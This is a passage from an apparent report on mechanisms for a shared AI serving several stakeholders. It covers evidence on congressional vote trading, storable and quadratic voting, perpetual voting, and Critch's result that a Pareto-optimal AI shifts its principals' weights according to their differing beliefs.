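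They can show more reciprocity than chance would produce, but they cannot confirm any particular trade. Their test also rules out only random errors as an explanation. Suppose a Democrat and a Republican both come from states with large fishing industries. Each might support the other's fishing bills against the model's prediction, because a single political scale does not capture their shared interest in fishing. That would look like a returned favour, and the random networks would not reproduce it, because each legislator in them departs from the prediction independently.

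The method also misses many real trades. It detects only yes votes, so it overlooks promises to help defeat a bill. It may miss members of group deals, and it cannot detect favours granted before a bill reaches a vote or bargains written into a single bill. The true amount of trading could be well above or below the figures in the table.

### Senators who went to the same university

Another approach is to study legislators who have reason to trust each other. In *Friends in High Places*, Cohen and Malloy (2014) used about 650,000 votes by 209 senators between 1989 and 2008 to test whether senators who had attended the same university voted alike. These ties usually date from decades before the votes, so senators can hardly have formed them to trade votes.

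Their opening example is a 2001 spending bill that benefited the energy industry. Phil Gramm, a Texas Republican, predictably supported it, but so did Zell Miller, a Democrat from Georgia, where the industry was small. Only five other Democrats voted for the bill, and Georgia's other Democratic senator opposed it. Gramm and Miller had both studied at the University of Georgia. But Miller often sided with Republicans and gave a keynote speech at their 2004 convention, so this vote alone is weak evidence of a favour.

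The statistical evidence is stronger. Cohen and Malloy controlled for how the senator's party voted, how the state's other senator voted, each senator's general tendency to vote yes, and anything that affected all senators on a particular vote. When the share of a senator's fellow alumni voting yes rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its typical variation, the senator was about 2 percentage points more likely to vote yes.

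Only fellow alumni with a local interest in a bill seemed to influence a senator's vote, which suggests that the effect is not just a matter of people from the same university thinking alike. Cohen and Malloy identified these interests by classifying bills by the industries they affected and checking whether each senator's state was home to any public companies in those industries. If a shared outlook explained the votes, a senator's votes should match those of alumni with no local interest at least as closely. The influence of interested alumni was over six times stronger than usual when the vote was close and the bill did not affect companies in the senator's own state, which is when a vote is most valuable to a friend and the senator gives up least by casting it. By this sharper measure, a rise of one standard deviation made a yes vote about 5 percentage points more likely, a little under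 60% of the influence that Cohen and Malloy attribute to the interests of a senator's state.

None of this proves that the friend returned the favour. A senator with no interest in a bill might follow a well-informed friend's advice, or do a favour and expect nothing in return. But Cohen and Malloy found that senators who resisted their network's influence could not later sway its other members, even on votes that mattered little to those members. This suggests that members expected favours to be returned, though Cohen and Malloy mention the result only in a footnote, without figures, and describe their overall case as circumstantial.

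In *Logrolling in Congress*, Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and Patacchini (2023) applied a similar idea to the House of Representatives from 2005 to 2015. They compared votes on the same bill in which different shares of a member's fellow alumni took a common position, so a shared interest in the bill's subject is less likely to explain why they voted alike. Members still tended to vote with their fellow alumni, especially on votes outside the policy area in which they sponsored most of their own bills.

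Battaglini and colleagues report that this tendency can be 55 times stronger when a vote matters neither to the member's party nor to the member's own agenda than when it matters to both. That ratio probably exaggerates the difference, because they scaled each estimate by how much the situation varied in the data. This scaling makes the influence of a rare situation look small, and only about 1% of votes concerned a member's main policy area.

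They also found that when one member supported another in this way, the other returned the support more than 90% of the time. But they counted a vote as support whenever it matched the vote of a fellow alumnus on a bill that mattered only to that alumnus. Two members of the same party would often vote alike without any deal. This helps explain why trading looks so much more common here than in Guerrero and Matter's results, which include only votes that went against expectations.

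### Nine votes for sugar

Vote trades are easier to detect when legislators decide many small, separate matters at once, as the US Congress did in the Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930. President Herbert Hoover had asked for higher tariffs on farm products and limited changes elsewhere. According to *The Hawley-Smoot Tariff and the Great Depression, 1928–1932* (Irwin, 2017), a House committee went through nearly 3,000 goods and heard from 1,100 people. Most were small or medium-sized producers, and almost all wanted to keep or raise the tariffs on competing imports. The resulting House bill raised 845 tariffs and cut 82. The government's Tariff Commission calculated that the bill would raise the average rate on taxed imports from 34.6% to 43.1%.

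A final vote along party lines can conceal a great deal of trading over what goes into a bill. The House passed the Smoot-Hawley tariff by 264 votes to 147, with 244 Republicans in favour and 134 Democrats against, and several researchers concluded from such figures that it was a party measure. In *Log-Rolling and Economic Interests in the Passage of the Smoot-Hawley Tariff* (1996), the economists Irwin and Kroszner instead examined Senate votes on tariffs for specific goods. They read the debates and used a logit model, which estimates how different factors affect the probability of a yes vote. They found that the producers in a senator's state had an important influence on these votes. They also identified coalitions of senators from states with unrelated interests, which succeeded in raising tariffs.

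Carolina Journal, drawing on Irwin's history, describes one of these bargains. Reed Smoot, the Utah senator who co-sponsored the Smoot-Hawley tariff, wanted more protection for his state's sugar beet growers. He persuaded nine senators to change their votes on sugar in exchange for higher tariffs on lumber, oil, cement and glass. This is much more direct evidence than a statistical pattern, because it shows what each side gave and received. But a tariff bill is an unusually favourable place to look for trades, because it has thousands of separate items and almost every senator has a local producer to protect.

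### Do trades pass bills that would have failed?

Smoot's deal probably changed the sugar tariff, since nine votes were a lot in a Senate of 96 members. Most of the other evidence does not show that trading changed a result. Guerrero and Matter found apparent trades on 173 Senate bills and 228 House bills, but they did not estimate how each bill would have fared without them. A bill that passes the Senate by 52 votes to 48 would still pass by 51 to 49 if one traded vote switched. If two switched, the vote would be tied, and the bill would fail unless the vice president voted for it.

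Counting the switches does not fully measure the effect of vote trading either. A sponsor who could not trade for votes might have weakened the bill to attract support, or never introduced it. Measuring the full effect would require knowing what the legislature would have done if trading had been impossible, which nobody observes.

Battaglini and colleagues looked at whether trading helps individual legislators pass their own bills. They mapped which House members supported one another and gave each member a centrality score, which was highest for those with many supporters who were themselves well supported. Members with higher scores were no more successful at moving their bills through Congress, in that two-year term or the next, and neither were members who gave a lot of support.

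The members who gave or received more support were, however, more likely to be promoted to a powerful committee, the party leadership or higher office. About one member in eight gained such a promotion in each two-year term, and one extra point of centrality raised the chance by about 1.5 percentage points. Battaglini and colleagues suggest that trading votes may signal loyalty. If they are right, a member who gives a vote today may get help with their career years later. A study that looks only for votes exchanged for votes would miss such trades. Another possible explanation is that members preparing to seek promotion put more effort into their relationships with colleagues.

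Some of the gains may be money for a legislator's home state. Cohen and Malloy examined earmarks, which are items in a spending bill that set aside money for a specific project and bypass the usual budget procedure. A one-standard-deviation rise in a senator's university ties to the three most powerful committees was associated with 5.4% more earmarked money for the senator's state, and a seat on one of those committees was associated with 10.8% more. Battaglini and colleagues measure success only by the progress of bills that a member sponsors, so their measure would not include a road or laboratory that the member secured in someone else's bill.

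### Does the public gain?

Money for one state may leave others worse off. Cohen and Malloy imagine a vote on building factories in Massachusetts instead of in neighbouring New Hampshire or Rhode Island. Massachusetts legislators might win the vote with the help of friends from California, who have almost nothing to lose, and the two neighbouring states would lose out. Support is easy to get from people who barely care about a result, but it can still do great harm to people who care a lot. Cohen and Malloy conclude that the overall effect of these trades on welfare is unclear.

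To measure the effect of a vote trade, researchers would have to know how much each bill mattered to everyone it affected and what would have happened without the trade. None of the studies of Congress includes that information. A group that uses an AI mediator could collect some of it by asking stakeholders to state their priorities before bargaining and recording the trades that follow. Stakeholders might exaggerate their priorities, however.

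Critics of logrolling point mainly to pork-barrel spending, in which everybody pays for projects that benefit only a few places. FEE, a free-market advocacy group, gives an example with three districts and two spending bills. District 1 receives benefits worth $120 and pays $110, and District 2 gains $5, so their representatives vote for each other's bills. District 3 pays but receives nothing. If all three pay the same amount, District 3 loses $110 and the country as a whole loses $95.

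The example shows that a trade can pass two wasteful bills, but not how often this happens. If the benefits were $220 for District 1 and $215 for District 2, the same trade would leave the country $105 better off, although District 3 would still lose $110. Buchanan and Tullock's farmers faced the same choice, since without trading they repaired no roads. Evidence that legislators trade votes for local projects therefore cannot show whether the public gains unless we also know what the projects are worth.

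The Smoot-Hawley tariff comes closest to a documented case of harm. Irwin quotes Hoover's later judgement that any tariff made by logrolling "is bound to be very bad in spots". Ranchers, for example, wanted higher tariffs on imported leather, and shoemakers objected. Congress usually settled such conflicts by giving both sides higher tariffs, as Carolina Journal recounts. Shoppers had no comparable representation, and other countries, which had no vote, raised their own barriers in response. Irwin does not accept the popular belief that the tariff caused the Great Depression, but he notes that Congress never again set the entire tariff schedule itself.

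The farm bill, which has long combined subsidies for farmers with food aid for poor Americans (food stamps), is a less clear-cut case. In R Street's *Amendments would take food-stamp funding out of farm bill*, the think tank's Andrew Moylan argued that this was classic logrolling. He said that urban liberals vote for the bill because of the food stamps, rural conservatives vote for it because of the subsidies, and both programmes escape serious reform. Someone who values food stamps could call the same bargain a success because it protects people with little political power. Whether the public gains therefore depends on a judgement about the programmes themselves, which can't be settled by studying voting patterns.

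Political scientists who study negotiation tend to be more favourable to package deals. *Negotiating Agreement in Politics* (Mansbridge and Martin, eds., 2013) is the report of an American Political Science Association task force set up at a time of deadlock in Congress. A US law normally needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president. The report recommends linking issues so that both sides can gain. Negotiators often fail to see that this is possible, and in research cited in the report, up to 60% of participants wrongly assumed that one side could gain only at the other's expense.

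Failure to agree can also be expensive. Guerrero and Matter cite an estimate that the US government shutdown of 2013 cost at least 0.3% of that quarter's economic output. A package that includes some wasteful projects might still be better than no budget. Critics of pork-barrel spending usually compare a deal with an ideal bill without the waste, while its defenders compare it with deadlock. Which comparison is right depends on what would have happened if the deal had failed.

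Mansbridge and Martin's report warns that a deal can benefit the negotiators and harm people who are not represented, such as future generations, people in insecure work and those who do not vote. It also limits its advice to situations in which every party could gain. Its case for package deals is therefore strongest when the negotiators represent nearly everyone affected and District 3's representative is not simply outvoted.

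The voting rule determines how many negotiators a deal can leave out. In the Council of the European Union, which is made up of ministers from the member governments, some decisions require unanimity, including most on taxation. Any government that expects to lose from a package can then block it or demand compensation. Most other decisions need only 55% of the governments, representing 65% of the population, so 15 of the 27 governments can be enough to pass a package over the objections of the other 12. The European Parliament must also agree to most laws, so it can trade its approval for concessions from the Council.

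Unanimity would have saved District 3 from paying for the other two, but it would also have let District 3 block a worthwhile project until the others gave it something in return. In the Council, a government with little interest in a decision can likewise threaten a veto to win a concession on something else. A higher threshold reduces the number of governments that a trade can harm against their will, but it also lets each government demand more for its vote.

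## Is it better to let each stakeholder save and spend only its own votes?

A veto gives a stakeholder the same power over every decision, including those it barely cares about. With a fixed budget of votes, a stakeholder can gain more say on one decision only by giving up say on others. Casella and Macé found that vote trading between voters is typically inefficient, and they consider budget rules of this kind the most promising way to improve on majority voting.

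### Casting a vote now or keeping it

The economist Alessandra Casella proposed such a rule in *Storable votes* (2005) for committees that meet regularly to vote yes or no. Her example was the council of the European Central Bank, which decides each month whether to change interest rates. Each member receives one vote per meeting and can cast it or save it, so a member who abstains at the first meeting can cast up to two votes at the second. The side with more votes wins. Members know how many votes the others have left, but not how strongly they feel about a proposal. In later versions, members receive all their votes at the start.

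Suppose a committee has two members and two meetings, and each member is equally likely to support or oppose any proposal. At the last meeting, both will spend whatever votes they have left, so their only choice is whether to cast a vote at the first. At either meeting, the member who casts more votes always wins. If they cast the same number, each wins 75% of the time, because they agree half the time and otherwise toss a coin. A member who casts fewer votes wins only when the two agree, which is 50% of the time.

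Casting a vote today therefore adds 25 percentage points to the chance of winning today, whatever the other member does, and takes 25 points off the chance of winning next time. If v is the member's intensity on today's proposal, d is the discount factor and m is the average intensity the member expects next time, it is worth casting the vote when

v > d × m.

If intensities range evenly from 0 to 1 and d is 1, the threshold is 0.5. At the first meeting, a member wins 87.5% of the time if their intensity is above the threshold and 62.5% of the time if it is below. Over the two meetings, each member can expect a payoff of about 0.78, compared with 0.75 if they couldn't save votes.

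Larger committees have more complicated thresholds, but Casella proved that a member never does better by casting fewer votes when it cares more. The number of votes a member casts therefore indicates how much it cares. Stakeholder B could win both decisions from a trusting AI by exaggerating how much today's mattered, but with storable votes it would have to use up votes it wanted next year.

Casella also compared saving votes with swapping a vote today for a vote at the next meeting, assuming everyone kept their promises. With two voters and two meetings, the two methods give identical results. With three voters, a swap gives the buyer two votes today and the seller two votes next time, so the voter left out has no influence on either decision. If a voter saves a vote instead, both of the others have more influence today. Storable votes gave a higher expected payoff than swaps for every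 distribution of intensities Casella tried.

### A minority that always loses

Storable votes can also help a group that has nothing to trade. *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2008) gives an example in which 100 people vote on three proposals. A majority of 55 supports all three and a minority of 45 opposes all three, with the following intensities.

| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 | Proposal 3 |
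|---|---|---|---|
| Each supporter | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Each opponent | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| All 55 supporters | 165 | 110 | 55 |
| All 45 opponents | 45 | 90 | 135 |

Under majority voting, every proposal passes. Each supporter gets 6 and each opponent gets nothing, for a total of 330. If Proposal 3 failed, each supporter would get 5 and each opponent 3, and the total would rise to 410. Logrolling cannot produce this result, because the supporters already win every vote and the opponents have no pivotal vote to offer them.

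Now suppose everyone has six votes and divides them among the proposals in proportion to intensity. The votes cast then match the bottom two rows of the table, so Proposal 3 fails by 135 to 55 and the other two pass. The minority wins only the proposal that matters a lot to its members and little to the majority.

The supporters could prevent even this defeat, since they have 330 votes and the opponents have 270. They would need to put 271 votes into Proposal 3 to be certain of winning it, which would leave 59 for the two proposals they care about more. That would work if the opponents put everything into Proposal 3, but if the supporters guessed wrong, the opponents could defeat Proposal 1 with 60 votes.

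The minority also faces a coordination problem. If all 100 people divide their votes evenly, the outcome is the same as under majority voting, and one opponent cannot change it by moving a few votes to Proposal 3. Casella and her co-authors proved that, with enough votes to save, there are always equilibria in which the minority sometimes wins, but in some cases there are also equilibria in which it never does.

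### Do people use stored votes well?

The best strategy is hard to calculate, because it depends on how many votes the others have and how they will use them. In *An experimental study of storable votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006) tested whether this difficulty matters, with 182 students in 13 laboratory sessions. Groups of two, three or six people voted on two or three proposals in a row. Each person had one regular vote for every proposal and an equal number of bonus votes to spend freely. They saw on a computer how much they would earn if the current proposal went their way, but not what later ones would be worth.

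The experimenters scored the results from 0 to 100, where 0 meant doing no better than tossing a coin whenever the group disagreed, and 100 meant always choosing the side with the greater total intensity.

| Group size | Ordinary voting, predicted | Storable votes, two proposals, predicted | Storable votes, three proposals, predicted | Average gain in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 37 | 53 | +38 |
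| 3 | 86 | 80–86 | 81 | −3 |
| 6 | 81 | 87 | 86 | +4 |

The theory's predictions accounted for 97.5% of the variation in scores between sessions. But individuals did not follow the theory's optimal strategy. In pairs with two proposals, that strategy is to spend both bonus votes at once if the first proposal is worth more than 50 points and to save both if it is worth less. Most people instead added one bonus vote for middling values and two for high ones. They did follow the basic principle of casting more votes when they cared more. In every two-proposal session, more than half the participants broke this principle in fewer than 10% of their choices.

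That was enough to obtain the predicted gains. Dividing bonus votes resembles the best strategy for the pair as a whole, which is to add one bonus vote between 33 and 66 points and two above that. If both members followed that strategy, they would score 44 instead of 37. The rule therefore seems to work despite ordinary mistakes, at least over two or three decisions.

The small loss in groups of three comes largely from the last vote, when people spend whatever they have left whether or not they care. In Casella's original version, one member might reach the last meeting with two votes while the other two have one each. That member can then force a coin toss over something trivial, even if both of the others disagree. Storable votes bring little improvement to offset this because ordinary voting already works well in a group of three, unlike in a pair, where every disagreement is a tie. Casella's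 calculations suggest that storable votes do better than ordinary voting if the group is large enough, if fewer people have extreme preferences or if the series of decisions is long enough. Three stakeholders with only two decisions might be better off with majority voting.

Casella, Palfrey and Riezman tested permanent minorities in 11 further sessions, usually with three people against two. Participants voted on two proposals and had two bonus votes each. Under majority voting, the minority would never have won. With storable votes, it won 22% to 26% of the time when everyone on the same side had the same intensity of preference, and its members earned 32% to 44% as much as members of the majority. When each person's intensity was independent, the minority won only about 15% of the time in groups of this size.

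On the same kind of 0-to-100 scale, storable votes scored 2 points higher than majority voting when intensities were shared and 10 points lower when they were independent. A minority whose members have different priorities can win a vote because one of them cares strongly, even if the minority as a whole does not. In that case, giving the minority more influence made the outcome fairer but lowered the total.

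### A bonus vote in student elections

*Protecting Minorities in Large Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2010) studthe use of a bonus vote outside the laboratory through a survey of students who had just voted in the 2006 elections at two Columbia University schools. The students rated the importance of each two-candidate contest from 1 to 10 and said where they would have cast one bonus vote. The survey offered only one because theory suggests that voters in large electorates should put all their extra votes on a single contest.

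There were 276 usable responses for three contests at one school and 502 for four contests at the other. Among these students, the bonus votes would not have changed any of the seven results. In one contest, the loser's supporters rated the result at 6.1 on average, compared with 4.9 for the winner's supporters. The loser also received more bonus votes, 38 to 30, but still trailed because it had only 195 regular votes to the winner's 230.

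Seven contests at two schools are too few to show how often a bonus vote would matter. The researchers therefore created 10,000 imaginary electorates for each school by drawing respondents at random, allowing the same person to appear more than once. At the school with four contests, the minority won at least one contest in 11% of these electorates if students used their bonus votes as they had said they would, and in up to 29% under other plausible assumptions. When the minority won, the total importance that voters attached to their victories rose in 86% to 96% of cases.

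At the other school, the minority won at least one contest in about 15% of the electorates, but the benefits were smaller and less consistent. The average effect on welfare was slightly negative when calculated from students' stated choices. In the closest races, the two sides felt about equally strongly, so a minority victory was as likely to result from chance as from stronger preferences. The bonus votes were also hypothetical, and the students who answered the survey were more engaged than other voters.

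### Making each extra vote cost more

A single bonus vote reveals only which decision matters most to someone. Quadratic voting is meant to reveal more by deducting v² units from a budget for v votes on a decision. One vote uses 1 unit, two use 4 and three use 9.

In the original form of quadratic voting, people buy votes on one decision with money and share out the proceeds. Casella and Macé describe a laboratory study by Goeree and Zhang (2017) in which 90% of experienced groups preferred this to majority rule. But the rich can afford to buy more votes than poor people who care just as much. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) avoids this by giving everyone the same budget of credits, which they can spend only on a set of issues.

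Suppose a voter has a budget of 1 credit, divisible into fractions, and K issues to spend it on. Let xₖ be the voter's intensity on issue k and vₖ the number of votes the voter casts on it. Assume that each extra vote raises the chance of winning by the same amount, c, on every issue and however many votes the voter has already cast. The voter then chooses the votes that maximise

c(x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + … + x_K v_K), subject to v₁² + v₂² + … + v_K² = 1.

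A little more voting on issue k brings a benefit of cxₖ per vote, at a cost of 2vₖ credits per vote. If the ratio of benefit to cost were higher on one issue than on another, the voter could gain by moving credits to it. At the best allocation, xₖ/vₖ is therefore the same for every issue, which means that votes are proportional to intensity. The budget determines the scale:

vₖ = xₖ / √(x₁² + x₂² + … + x_K²).

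The denominator is the length of the voter's intensity vector, which is the square root of the sum of the squared intensities. For a supporter in the three-proposal example, it is √(3² + 2² + 1²), or about 3.74. The supporter casts 0.80, 0.53 and 0.27 votes for the three proposals, using 64%, 29% and 7% of the budget. An opponent casts 0.27, 0.53 and 0.80 votes against them. Proposal 3 fails by about 36 votes to 15 and the other two pass, which is the result with the highest total payoff.

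If every vote used the same amount of the budget, a voter who believed that every vote had the same effect would spend the whole budget on one issue. All the supporters would choose Proposal 1, all the opponents would choose Proposal 3, and nobody would vote on Proposal 2. Voters have a reason to vote on lower priorities too because each additional vote on an issue uses more of the budget than the last.

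Dividing by the length means that someone with intensities of 300, 200 and 100 casts the same votes as someone with 3, 2 and 1. A stakeholder therefore cannot gain by multiplying all its claims by a hundred, and the group does not have to agree on a common scale. But a stakeholder with much more at stake on every issue gets no extra influence. The result has the highest total payoff only if everyone's intensity vectors are about the same length, or if the group decides to count everyone's interests as though they were.

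The assumption that each vote has a constant effect is also only approximate. A well-informed voter would move credits towards issues that looked close, where a vote is more likely to change the outcome. Casella and Macé note that nobody has rigorously analysed how strategic voters would behave over several issues, and suggest that quadratic voting may work well anyway if people overlook these subtleties, but AI agents voting for stakeholders might not overlook them. Voters can also save credits by pooling their budgets, since two people casting one vote each use fewer credits than one person casting two.

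### Four Californian ballot measures

Casella and Sanchez (2020), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, compared storable and quadratic votes in an online survey of Californians. They asked about four measures that campaigners were preparing for the November 2016 ballot. The measures concerned bilingual education, reporting undocumented immigrants, teachers' tenure and public votes on large infrastructure projects. Participants said how they would vote on each measure and divided 100 points among the four to show how important each one was.

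The usable responses came from 306 people who cast a storable bonus vote and 313 who used a simplified form of quadratic voting. The second group could cast a vote of weight 1 on all four measures, 1.2 on three, 1.5 on two or 2 on one. These weights are close to those the square-root rule gives (1, 1.15, 1.41 and 2). In this group, 40% chose to cast one vote of weight 2, although in theory this was the best choice for only 24%, given their stated priorities.

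Neither system changed the result on any of the four measures. Casella and Sanchez then drew 10,000 imaginary electorates from each group, as in the Columbia study, and tried several assumptions about how people would use their votes. According to Casella and Macé, minorities won at least one measure in 30% to 40% of them. Both systems achieved 80% to 99% of the possible improvement over random decisions, and majority voting achieved 72% to 95%. Casella and Sanchez's draft gives these averages:

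| Respondents | Majority voting | Storable votes | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storable-vote group | 71% | 85% | – |
| Quadratic-vote group | 94% | – | 98% |
| Both groups combined | 89% | 94% | 97% |

The bottom row is the fairest comparison of the two systems, because majority voting happened to work much better in one group than in the other. None of the differences between these averages was statistically significant. When Casella and Sanchez used participants' actual choices, minority victories also lowered total welfare in 28% of the storable-vote electorates where a minority won at least once, and in 36% of the quadratic-voting ones.

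Both systems therefore seem to improve modestly on majority voting, which already works fairly well. Casella and Macé ask whether the gain justifies abandoning a rule that people understand and accept. The case for change is stronger where the same stakeholders lose repeatedly, because they have the most to gain and the least reason to accept the existing rule.

### Requiring reports to match a known pattern

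Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, showed that a group can in theory do much better if it has many similar decisions to make. Under their mechanism, each person reports preferences on all the decisions, but must report each kind of preference as often as it occurs in a distribution that everybody knows.

Suppose the group knows that a stakeholder cares strongly about a random half of all decisions. When the stakeholder reports on 100 decisions, the rules require it to mark exactly 50 as important. Marking a trivial decision would use up a mark it needs for an important one, so its best strategy is to be as truthful as the quota allows. The group can then trust the marks and choose the side with more at stake.

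The quota matches what the stakeholder feels on average, but not necessarily what it feels about these particular decisions. With only two decisions, it must mark one as important, but half the time it will care strongly about both or neither, so on average a quarter of its reports will be false. With 100 decisions, the average is about 4%, and with 10,000 it is about 0.4%. It approaches zero as the number of decisions grows, so the result is exact only in the limit. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected one of that paper's definitions of approximate truthfulness, but confirmed that the proportion of lies still approaches zero.

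The mechanism doesn't require money or comparing people's utilities, and coalitions cannot manipulate it. But Casella and Macé point out that it was not designed for practical use. The organiser has to know how often each person holds each kind of preference, and preferences must be independent across people and decisions. A hospital that shares an AI system with other public services might care strongly about nearly every decision during an epidemic, but it would have to mark half of them as unimportant. Storable votes are less exact, but the organiser can set them up without knowing anything about the stakeholders' preferences.

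### Giving more weight to those who have lost

Perpetual voting, which the computer scientist Martin Lackner introduced in 2020, gives people more influence after they lose without asking them to save anything. Each person marks every option they find acceptable. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) describes one of Lackner's rules, which gives each person a weight of

1 / (1 + s),

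where s is the number of past decisions that satisfied them. The option with the greatest total weight wins.

Suppose two members of a group of three always want one option and the third always wants another, with ties going to the pair.

| Round | Combined weight of the pair | Weight of the third member | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | The pair |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | The pair, on a tie |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1 | The third member |
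| 4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | The pair |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | The pair, on a tie |
| 6 | 2/5 | 1/2 | The third member |

The pair wins two thirds of the time and the third member wins one third, in proportion to their numbers. Lackner called this property simple proportionality. *Perpetual Voting* (2021) lists two others he considered desirable. Bounded dry spells means that nobody waits too long for a satisfying decision. Independence of uncontroversial decisions means that decisions on which everyone agrees do not affect the rest.

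The 1/(1 + s) rule does not have this last property. After round 2 above, it is the third member's turn to win. But if the group first makes two decisions that please everybody, the pair's combined weight falls to 2/5 and the third member's falls to 1/3, so the pair wins again. Anyone who could add such decisions to the agenda could postpone the third member's turn.

Perpetual voting also ignores how strongly stakeholders feel, so one that loses a decision it barely cares about gains as much weight as one that loses something vital. Storable votes respond to this intensity but do not guarantee anyone a share of the wins. Perpetual voting therefore better suits a group that wants to share wins fairly and cannot reliably measure how much each one matters.

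Sharing wins fairly can reduce the total number of wins. In the six rounds above, majority voting would satisfy two people each time, or 12 in total, whereas Lackner's rule satisfies only 10. *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026) examines this loss for several stronger guarantees, which protect groups of voters who agree with one another. *Full Justified Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026) studies how to compute and verify outcomes that meet one such guarantee. Verification would help stakeholders who did not want to rely on an AI's claim that it had treated them fairly.

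Voters can also manipulate their weight by pretending not to like an option that will win anyway, so that the win does not count as a decision that satisfied them. *Online Temporal Voting* (2026) looks for rules that discourage lying when future decisions are unknown. It achieves a weaker form of protection, not a complete one, and shows that a rule that rewards honesty can become fair as the number of decisions grows. It mentions groups of language models that must repeatedly combine their outputs as one possible use.

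Another difficulty is that nobody knows whether a decision satisfied someone who did not vote. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) proposes that artificial delegates represent absent voters. The record of who has won would then depend on how well each delegate predicted its voter's preferences.

### Surprises, savings and the order of votes

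In Casella's model, members don't know how they will feel about future proposals, but they do know how many there will be and how strong their preferences are likely to be. Real stakeholders often know neither. A stakeholder that spends its votes in spring may have none left for an emergency in autumn. Casella did not allow members to borrow votes from future meetings, partly because people in office could then use up their successors' influence.

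Cautious stakeholders might respond by hoarding votes. Early votes would then show little about how strongly stakeholders cared, and a stakeholder with a large stock could dominate a later decision. The laboratory studies cannot show how serious this would be, because participants made only two or three decisions in a row and knew when the series would end.

Casella suggested that votes could expire after a fixed number of meetings, to keep the mathematics manageable when a series has no end. Expiry would also limit how many votes anyone could accumulate. But people would have a reason to spend old votes on whatever came up before they expired, which would repeat the problem of the last meeting on a smaller scale.

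Whoever sets the agenda may also gain an advantage. A chair who wants to win a decision about data sharing could schedule several contentious matters first, hoping that opponents would use up their votes. Casella raised this possibility in 2005, but noted that the freedom to save votes might also protect against it. If opponents can see the data-sharing decision coming, they can save their votes for it and let the chair win the earlier decisions.

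Casella later analysed two models in which the chair chooses the order of decisions. Casella and Macé report that the chair gained in both, but the other voters did not lose substantially. Those models assume that voters anticipate the chair's strategy, which is harder if the chair can add new items without warning. The chair could also divide one matter into two, so that opponents had to spend votes twice to stop it.

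An AI mediator that scheduled the votes would have the same power, even if it never cast a vote. Publishing the order in advance would help stakeholders plan. The group could also vote on a batch of decisions at once, as the Californians did. The order would then no longer matter, but stakeholders could no longer use early results to decide how to spend their remaining votes.

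## How should an AI serving several parties shift its priorities over time?

Under voting rules, stakeholders make each decision themselves. They could instead let a shared AI decide, after agreeing on a policy that specifies what it will do in response to anything it might observe. An AI that gives A and B equal weight can side with A today and B next year without changing those weights, if A cares more about today's decision and B cares more about next year's. The weights may have to change if the stakeholders disagree about what will happen, or if some are more patient than others.

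### A fixed weighted sum

Harsanyi, who defended comparisons of people's utilities, also proved a famous theorem about adding them up. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, restates it for a machine that acts for two parties. If the parties have the same beliefs, every Pareto optimal policy maximises the expected value of

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂,

where U₁ and U₂ are their utilities and the weights w₁ and w₂ never change.

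To see why, plot each policy as a point, with A's expected utility on one axis and B's on the other. If two points are available, so is every point on the straight line between them, because the AI can choose between the two policies at random before it starts. The available points therefore form a shape with no dents. Pareto optimal policies lie on its outer edge, and at each of these points a straight line can touch the shape without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives the ratio of weights for which the policy is best.

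The theorem does not specify how to choose the weights. Critch points out that even a policy that serves only one of the two parties is Pareto optimal.

### When the parties expect different things

Critch proved that fixed weights can leave both parties worse off if their beliefs differ. After the AI has made observations o, a Pareto optimal policy must give party i a weight of

wᵢ × Pᵢ(o),

where wᵢ is the party's starting weight and Pᵢ(o) is the probability that the party gave in advance to those observations, given what the AI did. The AI must also use each party's own beliefs to estimate how well an action will serve that party.

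The proof relies on the fact that the AI can choose a different action after each possible observation. Before it starts, party i's expected utility is a sum over everything the AI might observe. Each term is Pᵢ(o) multiplied by Eᵢ(o), the utility that the party would expect after o. The AI can maximise the weighted total one observation at a time, so after o it maximises

w₁P₁(o)E₁(o) + w₂P₂(o)E₂(o).

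If both parties gave o the same probability, the ratio of the weights does not change, and the result is Harsanyi's.

In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90% sure that it will see a green one. Neither cares about the colour, but they can bet on it.

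| Policy | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Always give Alice the cake | 30 | 0 |
| Always split it | 20 | 20 |
| Always give Bob the cake | 0 | 30 |
| Give it to Alice if red and to Bob if green | 27 | 27 |

Suppose the starting weights are 0.5 each. If the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 13.5, splitting it scores 10 and giving it to Bob scores 1.5. If the cake is green, giving it to Bob scores highest by the same calculation.

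No fixed weights can produce this policy. If Alice's share of the total weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot splits the cake whatever its colour, and Alice and Bob each expect 20. If her share is below one third, Bob always gets the whole cake. At exactly one third, the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob, so Alice can expect at most 20. Likewise, Bob can expect at most 20 if Alice's share is two thirds or more.

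Small disagreements may not affect the outcome. If Alice thought red 60% likely and Bob thought it 40% likely, a red cake would shift the weights to 60% and 40%, and the robot would still split it. But small shifts accumulate over many observations. If Alice gave each of ten independent events a probability of 60%, Bob gave each 40%, and all ten occur, her weight relative to his rises by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

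### A simulated bet

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tried this in FrozenLake, a simple simulated world in which an agent crosses a grid. The agent served two parties, or principals, who wanted it to reach different goals. One, the optimist, believed every move would succeed. The other, the sceptic, believed the ice was slippery and a move would fail 20% of the time.

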